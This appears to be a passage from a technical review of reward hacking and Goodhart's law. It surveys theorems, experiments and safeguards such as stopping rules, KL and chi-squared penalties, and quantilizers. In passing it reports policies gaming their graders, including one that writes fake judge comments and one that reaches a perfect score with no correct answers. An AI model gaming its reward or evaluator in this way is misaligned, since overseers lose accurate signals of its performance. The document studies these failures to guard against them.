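The most robust proxy would be one where higher proxy reward never meant lower true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call such a proxy *unhackable*. Their example is a robot that chooses which rooms to clean from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy counts. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would value twice as much.

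Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe, depending on the values. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

In these examples the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can randomise, even the proxy that omits only the kitchen can increase while the true reward falls. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time earns 0.9 from the proxy and 1.9 in true reward. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, its proxy reward rises to 1 and its true reward falls to 1.

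Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because when two linear functions rise in different directions, some change of policy from any point inside the polytope raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still have room to move in every direction.

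For a finite set of policies, there is nearly always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward without being constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can only agree with the true reward, reverse it or be constant.

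Language models assign probabilities to their outputs, so the finite result gives their developers little reassurance. Any useful but imperfect proxy allows some policy change that raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. But unhackability is a very strict standard, since it covers policy changes that no optimiser would make. Skalse and colleagues point out that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Even unlimited optimisation of a hackable proxy can maximise the true reward. If the garden robot's true reward is 4x + y and its proxy is 4x + 3y, the proxy is hackable, yet both rewards are highest when the robot always mows and always trims. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a looser definition from 2025, under which hacking means ending with less true reward than a reference policy.

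### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimisation leads to a decline. They used four kinds of environment:

- grids of up to 14 by 14 squares
- smaller grids with a cliff the agent can slip off
- random environments with 2 to 512 states
- branching trees

In each environment, the researchers drew a true reward and a second reward at random. They then blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, each further from the true reward than the last.

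They increased the optimisation pressure in two ways. One was to add a bonus for random behaviour to the proxy reward, then shrink the bonus. The other was to choose each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its long-run proxy value, then make that growth steeper. To measure the damage, they rescaled the true reward so that the worst policy earns 0 and the best earns 1, then subtracted its value at full pressure from the highest value it reached as the pressure increased. They call this difference the *normalised drop height*.

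*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure includes any drop, however small, and small drops were much more common than large ones. It also depends on how the rewards were chosen, which was at random. A commenter on the forum post of the same name called that assumption extremely dubious. Designers choose proxies for a reason, so the share could be higher or lower for real proxies.

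The patterns within the data are probably more informative. Proxies further from the true reward led to larger drops (a correlation of 0.29) and earlier turning points. Drops were slightly larger when the agent gave more weight to the future. The number of states made no detectable difference, which gives some reason to expect the same effect in larger environments.

### Why the true reward turns down

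For example, suppose the garden robot's proxy is 4x + 3y and it starts by acting at random, so x and y are both 0.5. The proxy rises fastest when x and y increase in the ratio 4 to 3, which takes the robot to x = 1 and y = 0.875. There it always mows, so it can raise the proxy further only by trimming more. It therefore moves along the side of the square to the corner where y = 1.

What this does to the true reward depends on what the owner wants:

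| True reward | Angle to the proxy | At the start | On reaching the side | At the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x + y | 23° | 2.5 | 4.875 | 5 |
| x + 4y | 39° | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 4x − y | 51° | 1.5 | 3.125 | 3 |
| 4x − 4y | 82° | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The angle is between the directions in which the two rewards rise fastest. If it is below 90°, the true reward rises at first, while the robot can move freely. At the side of the square, the robot has to change direction, and an owner who dislikes trimming then loses reward. In the last row, this loss cancels the entire gain.

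The true reward can decrease along this side only if its angle to the proxy exceeds 37°, the angle between the proxy's direction and a line perpendicular to the side. A larger angle doesn't always cause a decrease. The owner in the second row, at 39°, puts more weight on trimming than the proxy does and keeps gaining.

In larger environments the optimiser's path meets more boundaries, and each one may turn it in a direction that lowers the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the optimiser always takes the steepest route, the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases. The path therefore points less and less in the proxy's direction, so later turns are more likely to lower the true reward. This explains why more optimisation pressure is riskier and why close proxies fail less often. An angle of zero between the two rewards means they rank all policies identically, as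 in Skalse's theorem.

### A rule for stopping early

A designer doesn't know the true reward, but may be able to put an upper bound θ on its angle to the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from such a bound. Let π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on be the successive policies. The optimiser should stop at the first πᵢ for which

( J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ) ) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin(θ) × ‖MR‖

Here J is the expected proxy reward, and the left-hand side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance between occupancy measures. MR is the proxy reward without the parts that no policy can influence, and its length ‖MR‖ is the fastest rate at which the proxy can rise. If α is the angle between the next step and the proxy's direction, the rule is to stop as soon as α + θ exceeds 90°. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round.)

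For the garden robot, the proxy rises at a rate of 5 until the robot reaches the side and at a rate of 3 afterwards. The ratio is 0.6, the sine of 37°. The robot continues to the corner if the bound is 37° or less, and stops on reaching the side if the bound is larger.

The rule guarantees that no step before the stop lowers any true reward whose angle to the proxy is within θ. This holds for any optimiser, although one that doesn't follow the steepest route may stop sooner than it needs to. If θ is too small, the guarantee fails and the rule may give no protection.

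The paper also claims that, if the gain per unit of distance keeps falling, the rule picks whichever policy on the path has the best worst-case true reward. This is true for the garden robot but can fail with more choices, because different steps may lower different candidates for the true reward. Suppose the robot has three jobs, with proxy weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33, and θ is 25°. For true rewards of the same length as the proxy, the worst-case gain is about 0.613 where the rule stops and 0.617 at the end of the path.

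Caution has a price. With a bound of 51°, the rule saves 0.125 for the owner whose true reward is 4x − y, but costs 0.5 for the owner whose true reward is x + 4y. Karwowski and colleagues found that the rule prevented every drop in their experiments and often gave up a lot of true reward:

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
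| Grid, random rewards | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grid with a cost-free path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

Stopping could not help most runs because they had no drop to prevent. Among the runs with a drop, a fitted line shows that stopping lowered true reward on average unless the drop was at least about a fifth of its full range. The paper's theoretical limit on the loss is too loose to help much. For the owner with 4x − y, it allows a loss of up to 4.2 compared with the best policy, but the actual loss is 0.875.

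Penalising distance from a safe policy can involve a similar trade-off. In many of the grid-world runs in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), no penalty weight ranked the policy with the highest true reward above both the safe policy and the reward-hacking policy.

### When full optimisation is right

The stopping rule protects against the worst candidate for the true reward, but a designer may care more about the average. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that earns reward for every turn it spends on the correct one of two squares, and gives the left square a 50.1% probability of being correct and the right square 49.9%. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever, because dividing its time would waste turns crossing the middle and earn less on average. This looks like a typical Goodhart failure,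 since a tiny difference in probability makes the right square irrelevant. Yet even someone who wanted the right square would agree to a policy of staying on the more probable square if they didn't yet know which one that would be.

The same reasoning applies to the garden. Suppose the owner's true reward is equally likely to be 4x − y or x + 4y. Stopping at the side earns an average of 3.81, while continuing to the corner earns 4. Stopping is better than continuing only if the probability of 4x − y exceeds 80%, but trimming then has a negative expected value, so never trimming would be better still. Because expected reward is also linear, no policy beats the best corner on average, and a designer with accurate probabilities never gains by stopping partway there.

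Armstrong's argument has four conditions. First, the robot must weigh all the candidate rewards instead of maximising the most probable one. If a third square were worth 0.7 under the left-hand reward and 0.5 under the right-hand one, its expected value would be 0.60, against 0.501 for the left square, and the robot should go there. Second, the true reward must be among the candidates and must not be penalised for being complicated. Third, the candidates need a common scale, or the robot will put its effort into whichever is easiest to satisfy. Fourth, the rewards must include any diminishing returns. If each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the last, the best policy keeps returning to both squares. Armstrong thinks the second condition is the hardest to meet.

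Unlike Karwowski's team, Armstrong assumes that the designer has a list of candidate rewards that includes the true one and gives it a fair probability. The team's stopping rule needs neither, so it can also protect a true reward that nobody has thought of, provided that the angle between that reward and the proxy is within the bound. Designers should optimise fully if they trust their probabilities, but they have a reason to stop early if they trust only the bound.

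In a comment on Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah adds that the argument assumes the robot can't learn anything more about the true reward. If it can, he thinks fully optimising the current estimate is almost always worse. Karwowski and colleagues similarly suggest using their stopping rule to decide when to collect more information, instead of stopping optimisation permanently.

The bound itself is hard to justify. Another commenter on the team's forum post objects that typical Goodhart failures are extremal ones, where the proxy stops being even approximately right. Gans's three-output example supports this objection. Under the base policy, the correlation between the proxy and the true value is 0.88, and reading that as the cosine of an angle would give about 28°. But the angle in the stopping rule gives the rare hack as much weight as the two common answers, and it is exactly 90°. (The rule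 would still stop before the true value fell in this case, if the optimiser started from equal probabilities, because any bound above 7° is enough.)

In practice, estimating an occupancy measure in a large environment takes a lot of computation, and the estimates are noisy. Training a language model may also be nothing like following the steepest path through a polytope.

### Abrupt changes in behaviour

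In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used larger simulations and trained neural networks as policies. They wrote nine proxies for four environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured a different quantity, and one covered only part of the road.

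| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
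| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of the patient's costs | Yes | No |

The team mainly varied the size of the network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. In one traffic task, the policy controlled cars joining a motorway, and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road. The average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer slowed down. However, the average journey time also rose because the cars on the slip road never arrived.

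In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but the public faced strict rules before it could see a reason for them. In the diabetes task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk by using more insulin. The true reward fell only because the team defined it as the patient's costs, so whether the result counts as a failure depends on that choice.

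Pan and colleagues also increased capability in other ways. Finer control over acceleration in the traffic task lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. More testing for infections had a similar but weaker effect. In Riverraid, one proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. Larger networks had done no harm with this proxy, but longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The Qwen step grader also withstood one form of optimisation pressure and failed under another.

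One plausible explanation for the abrupt change in behaviour is that greater capability makes new policies available. Suppose merging has a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of 10, while blocking the slip road has a proxy reward of 11 and a true reward of 4. If only networks above a certain size can learn to block the road, the true reward falls from 10 to 4 at that size. Jumps can also occur in a fixed polytope, because the best policy is at a corner. If the garden proxy's weight on trimming changes from slightly positive to slightly negative, the best policy switches from always trimming to never trimming.

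This limits what a developer can learn by extrapolating a smooth curve, which is reasonable only as long as more pressure brings more of the same kinds of behaviour. Results from the smaller traffic networks show how well merging works, but they contain no information about blocking the road. Averaging over many prompts smooths the curves for language models, but a hack that works on almost every prompt, such as the fake judge comments that Kenton's policy learned to write, could still cause a sudden drop.

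The correlation between proxy and true reward wasn't a reliable warning sign either. It was lower in trained policies than at the start of training, but in most tasks it stayed clearly positive even when the true reward had fallen.

As an alternative to extrapolation, Pan and colleagues compared each new policy with a smaller one that people had checked. They tested three detectors that measured how differently the two policies acted, on five tasks with 10 to 23 policies each. At best, a detector had an 89% chance of rating a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, compared with 50% for guessing. But every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. For the cars that blocked the slip road, the two detectors that averaged the differences over time scored 53% and 55%, while the one that used the range of the differences scored 71%.

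## When staying close to the base policy protects and when it does not

The KL penalty, the most common safeguard in RLHF, also compares a new policy with one that people have already checked. During training, it subtracts β times the KL divergence between the two policies from the average proxy reward. In Gao's experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early, but those experiments measured typical results. A developer may also want a guarantee that limits how much harm a wrong reward can do when the base policy is acceptable and the new policy stays close to it.

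### A large error at a tiny KL

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether staying close to the base policy protects depends on the distribution of the proxy's errors. The paper treats the proxy as the true reward plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as in a power law. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, as in a normal distribution.

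Suppose the base policy produces a certain output with probability 10⁻¹², and the reward model overrates it by 1,000,000. A new policy gives this output a probability of 0.001 and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its average proxy reward is about 1,000 higher, and its KL is

0.001 × log(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.02 nats

An output that is a billion times as likely under the policy as under the base policy has a log-ratio of 20.7 nats. The policy returns it only once in a thousand responses, so it adds about 0.02 nats to the KL divergence. Even with β at 10,000, the penalty would offset only about 200 of the 1,000 points.

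If the error is normally distributed, by contrast, 0.02 nats could raise its average by at most 0.2 standard deviations, because the ceiling of σ√(2K) that Aouad and colleagues prove for rewards also applies to errors. Raising it by 1,000 standard deviations would take 500,000 nats.

With heavy tails, the same gain gets cheaper as the policy moves to rarer and more extreme outputs. In this table, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², and each policy gains at least about 1,000 in proxy reward:

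| Outputs overrated by at least | Base probability | New probability | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000001 | 0.00003 |

If the probability were e⁻ˣ instead, every row would require about 1,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite average, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL from the base policy. The proof also applies to language models, which generate a response token by token and receive a reward for the finished text.

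If the true reward is light-tailed, its average at a KL near zero is no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this combination of unlimited proxy reward and no real gain *catastrophic Goodhart*, though the theorem establishes less harm than the name implies. For a normally distributed true reward, the ceiling also limits how far the average can fall, so a policy at 0.02 nats can't lose more than 0.2 standard deviations, however wrong the proxy is. A small KL does not limit the harm when the true reward has a heavy tail of terrible outcomes. If the overrated output did damage worth 1,000,000, the average true reward would fall by 1,000.

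Training may never find such a policy. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the policy produces, and a million samples from the base policy would have a one-in-a-million chance of including this one. Training would probably have to reach it through less extreme outputs with rising scores. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how training proceeds, and think that proxy reward and KL would more likely grow together. They are more worried about developers who adjust β to hold the KL near a target. A policy that has reached the target can still raise its proxy reward by making its rare hacks more extreme, and may lose ordinary quality in the process.

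### Light tails are not enough

When the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the best policy under a KL penalty gains as much true reward at a given β as it would from a perfect proxy, though with a larger KL divergence from the base policy. This policy weights each base probability by exp(proxy/β), which is exp(true reward/β) × exp(error/β). Because the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor doesn't affect the true reward's distribution. If the true reward has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. Kwa and colleagues state these results for light-tailed error in general, but they need tails thinner than any exponential. With an exponential tail, the penalised reward has no maximum once β is small enough.

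They find the same division when a developer keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a rising threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, very high scores are almost always due to huge errors, so the average true reward of the remaining outputs returns to the base policy's. If the error is independent and its tail is thinner than any exponential, the average true reward grows without limit.

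Independence matters as much as the tails, as one of their examples shows. The true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For outputs between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and for all others it is zero. The proxy is therefore right on average at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. But an output that deserves a score above 10 turns up about once in 10²³ draws, while a mediocre output that gets such a score by error turns up about once in two million. As the threshold rises from 1 to 3, the average true reward of the accepted outputs falls from 0.74 to 0.34. (The paper gives the eventual limit as 0. It is actually 1, but either way the true reward doesn't grow without limit.)

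Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao's team saw true reward decline even though reward models appear to have light tails. This is plausible, since reward models make particular mistakes on certain kinds of text, such as overrating long answers. Kwa and colleagues also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the public ones they tested.

### The tails of two reward models

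"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested an OpenAssistant reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. It used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat. It then compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which settles on a stable value if the tail follows a power law.

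The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor substitute for text from a base policy. Overall, the evidence favoured light tails.

Sampling can't reveal much about outputs rarer than one in 16,000, so the team also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. The best one scored only about 2.2, and its probability under Llama was about 10⁻⁵⁸². A policy that returned it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, far less than it would gain by selecting ordinary outputs at the same KL.

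The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out a dangerous one. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Two reward models are a small sample, particularly since future rewards may come from heavy-tailed sources, such as a trading agent's profits.

Developers can avoid heavy tails by restricting the reward to a fixed range. For a reward between 0 and 1, a standard inequality limits the change in the average reward to √(K/2), which is 0.1 when K is 0.02 nats. But a trading agent with clipped rewards would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one, so it would have no incentive to prefer the smaller loss. A fixed range also doesn't make a proxy robust. The Qwen step grader's scores could not exceed 1, yet a policy trained against it still reached a perfect score with no correct answers.

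### Capping how much likelier an output can become

KL grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability, so a rare output can become much more likely without raising KL much. A stricter safeguard limits the change itself. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy reward and draws one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary from Taylor's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states that the expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's. This holds because no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely. With q = 0.1, the probability of the overrated output could rise only from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹.

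Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, since it makes no output more than n times as likely. But the quantilizer gains the most proxy reward for any given cap. The table shows the average gains for a normally distributed proxy, in standard deviations:

| No output more likely than | Quantilizer | Gain | Best-of-n | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times its base probability | q = 0.1 | 1.75 | n = 10 | 1.54 |
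| 100 times | q = 0.01 | 2.67 | n = 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 times | q = 0.001 | 3.37 | n = 1,000 | 3.24 |

A developer who lowers the cap from 1,000 to 10 loses about half the possible gain but reduces the limit on harm by a factor of 100.

The guarantee limits risk only relative to the base policy. If the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that to one in 10,000. The cap also applies only to a single choice. Ten successive choices with q = 0.1 could make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely, so a developer would need to quantilize whole plans instead of single steps. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

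Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out another condition. Suppose the proxy never underrates an output, and on average it overrates the base policy's outputs by k. Then

true reward ≥ average proxy reward − k/q

The output overrated by 1,000,000 adds only 10⁻⁶ to k, so at q = 0.001 it could cause an expected loss of at most 0.001. Heavy tails are harmless here if the average error is small. *Another view of quantilizers* explains that, for some q, a quantilizer is the best choice against the worst true reward compatible with a given k.

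The guarantee disappears if the proxy can also underrate outputs without limit, because the errors may cancel out on average. If the proxy overrates half the base policy's outputs by 100 points and underrates the other half by 100 points, the average error is zero, but a quantilizer might choose only from the overrated half.

Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game by training networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In all three, the quantilizers earned more true reward than a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the proxy. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on one control task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other and on pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. A small q leaves little data to learn from, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball games is only about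 four games.

### Penalising the ratio

A penalty can also grow with the change in probability instead of its logarithm. The *chi-squared divergence* is

χ² = (average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the new policy's outputs) − 1

The policy that returned the overrated output once in a thousand responses had a KL of 0.02 nats, but its χ² is about 1,000,000.

The average of any quantity under the new policy differs from its average under the base policy by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the base policy. In the example, the overrated output gives the error a standard deviation of 1, and √χ² is 1,000, so the extra error can be at most 1,000 points, which is exactly what the policy gained. This protection requires the error to have a finite variance, whereas a quantilizer requires only a finite average. The power-law error in the earlier table has a finite average but an infinite variance,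 so a quantilizer can guarantee a limit on the average error, but a χ² penalty can't.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this inequality to guard against reward hacking in the looser sense mentioned earlier, where the policy ends with less true reward than the base policy. They call a reward a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive under the base policy. In Gans's three-output example, best-of-10 is past the turning point but is not yet hacking in this looser sense, while best-of-19 is.

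To get a guarantee, measure the gains in proxy and true reward in standard deviations under the base policy. The part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward has a variance of 1 − r², so optimisation can inflate it by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Subtracting this from the proxy gain leaves

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Gans's proxy has r = 0.88. The last two columns convert the results back to his scale:

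| Policy | KL (nats) | χ² | Guaranteed change in true value | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the good answer | 0.71 | 1.0 | +0.086 | +0.157 |
| 95% good answer, 5% hack | 0.67 | 1.0 | +0.091 | +0.132 |
| Best-of-19 | 1.11 | 5.0 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Always the hack | 3.91 | 49 | −0.373 | −0.343 |

A developer who maximised the right-hand side of the formula would choose the second policy, because it has the highest guarantee. The developer would not need to know where the true value peaks, but would need to know r. If they estimated r from 50 outputs of the base policy, they would have a 36% chance of seeing no hacks. Proxy and true value would then appear perfectly correlated, and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

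For agents that take many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to occupancy measures instead of action probabilities, because small changes in action probabilities can add up. If an agent's chance of an irreversible mistake rises from 0.1% to 1% per step, the KL divergence grows by only 0.014 nats per step, but the chance of making the mistake within 100 steps rises from 10% to 63%. They prove that almost any penalty on action probabilities alone fails to guarantee a minimum true reward in general. For a chatbot that gives one response, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

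They tested the penalties in five environments, three of which came from Pan's study. Higher numbers are better, and the chatbot's true reward is a large reward model's score:

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
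| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty prevented hacking in every task, but it kept only 11% of the possible improvement in the pandemic task, compared with about 85% in the traffic and glucose tasks. Good pandemic policies may be very unlike the base policy, and any penalty for leaving the base policy discourages good departures as well as bad ones.

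The advantage over KL is less certain for the chatbot, where the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the spread among the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best penalty strength for each method by its true reward, which a developer usually couldn't do. They found that a policy could hack the chatbot's "true" reward model too, so they did not train the chatbot on it.

The guarantee does not ensure an improvement. For a single response chosen from a finite list, a small enough shift towards higher proxy scores always makes the right-hand side positive. In longer tasks, that shift may be impossible in the environment, and the safest policy may be the base policy.

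### A version of best-of-n that more samples don't harm

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply χ² to selection among samples. (This is not the Huang whose team proposed R2M.) They compare best-of-n with some better policy that it might hope to match. Let C be one plus that policy's χ² from the base policy, and let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error on the base policy's outputs. For rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms, the true reward lost by using best-of-n is at most

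C/n + ε√n

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough output, which falls as n grows. The second is the loss from choosing overrated outputs. Because best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, it can multiply the average squared error by at most n.

With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the limit on the loss is lowest at about 0.22, when n is a little over 200. It rises to 0.33 at n = 1,000 and to 1 at n = 10,000, where it guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss itself also grows with √n for some combinations of base policy, proxy and true reward. For the same C and ε, the best guarantee any method can offer is on the order of ε√C, or 0.04. Best-of-n can come close to the best possible rate if the better policy never makes any single output much more likely than the base policy does, but Huang and colleagues expect this condition to be much harder to meet.

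Their alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, samples from the policy that maximises proxy reward minus β × χ². This policy discards outputs below a cutoff score and weights the rest in proportion to how far they exceed it. With a KL penalty, the weights instead grow exponentially with the score, and for some problems no β achieves the best guarantee. The algorithm draws n outputs to estimate the cutoff, then draws more and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight.

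With the right β, the loss is on the order of ε√C. For any fixed β, a larger n only brings the algorithm closer to its target policy, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell for several base policies, while accuracy under the new method did not decline in this way.

The method needs somewhat more samples than best-of-n, about 400 compared with 200 in the example before constants and logarithms. The larger difficulty is choosing β, because the right value depends on C and ε, which a developer may not know. A large β forgoes improvement, and a small one restores overoptimisation. In Gans's example, each method has a setting that gives the highest true value:

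| Method | Highest true value | Share of hacks at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.743 | 2% |
| Best-of-n | 0.844 | 8% |
| KL penalty | 0.862 | 7% |
| χ² penalty | 0.878 | 4% |
| Quantilizer | 0.880 | 4% |

The stricter limits do better because they remove mediocre answers while adding fewer hacks. This ranking comes from one small example in which a rare hack scores only slightly above the good answer. If a developer keeps loosening any of the four limits, the true value still falls to 0.4.

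## Fixed objectives under a very capable optimiser

The safeguards in the previous section limit how far a policy can move from behaviour that people have already checked. Without such a limit, a sufficiently capable system would find whatever scores highest on its proxy among all the outcomes it can bring about. Nobody can safely test this, so the evidence is theoretical and depends heavily on the assumptions.

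### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that reward some of the features a person values and ignore the rest. In the paper's model, the person always prefers more of each feature, but resources are limited, so beyond some point a system can increase one feature only by reducing another.

If optimisation settles at a final state, every feature the reward function ignores ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could lower an ignored feature slightly, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded one, and score higher.

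This needn't leave the person worse off. To show that it will, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add two conditions. First, states of the world that are too extreme in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, as they are, for example, if each feature has diminishing returns. (Formally, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a closed and bounded set.) Second, at least one feature the proxy ignores must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. Under both conditions, fully optimising any incomplete proxy eventually lowers utility below any given level, whatever algorithm the system uses.

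Suppose a recommender system affects two features, advertising revenue a and users' well-being w, whose sum can be at most 10. (The paper's example has four features.) Let the true utility be 100 − 2⁵⁻ᵃ − 2⁵⁻ʷ, so each additional unit of either feature adds half as much utility as the last. The proxy counts only revenue.

| Revenue | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (start) | 8 | 91.9 |
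| 5 | 5 | 98.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 91.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 68.0 |
| 12 | −2 | −28.0 |
| 15 | −5 | −924.0 |

Full optimisation only returns utility to where it started if well-being can't fall below 2, but the loss is unlimited if well-being has no lower limit. The harm also depends on diminishing returns. If the true utility were a + w, each extra unit of revenue would exactly make up for a lost unit of well-being, and the system could trade one for the other forever without lowering utility.

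In a published review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one NeurIPS reviewer took the theorem to mean roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if the space contains an arbitrarily bad area. That summary is fair. The theorem assumes that disaster is physically possible and shows that a competent optimiser will get there unless its proxy includes every feature. It doesn't show that real proxies omit features that can fall low enough to cause disaster.

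### Competence without the right goal

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to tell a system about their preferences to make its proxy reward safe. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of how the system achieves them. The system they model knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

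The paper defines catastrophe by comparison with two levels of performance. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward from acting without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward from competently optimising an objective chosen without that information. To illustrate, the paper compares two robots. One is controlled by an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximises a reward computed by an untrained network, so it rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

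Choosing a policy at random can be safer than optimising a random objective. Suppose only one of 100 possible outcomes is acceptable, but half of all policies lead to it, much as most random movements leave a robot on the floor. A randomly chosen policy produces the acceptable outcome half the time, while a system that can bring about any outcome and optimises a random objective produces it 1% of the time.

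Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the level achieved by acting blindly and the level achieved by optimising an unrelated objective. The definition is therefore useful only where optimising an unrelated objective is worse.

### How many bits a safe proxy needs

Let V be the threshold and q a baseline term, which is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward under the unrelated objective. Let p be the *attainability*, the chance that a capable system trying to bring about a particular outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. If outcomes differ in attainability, p is the highest value. If the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, and also independent of what the environment makes attainable, a proxy that keeps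 performance at or above V must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

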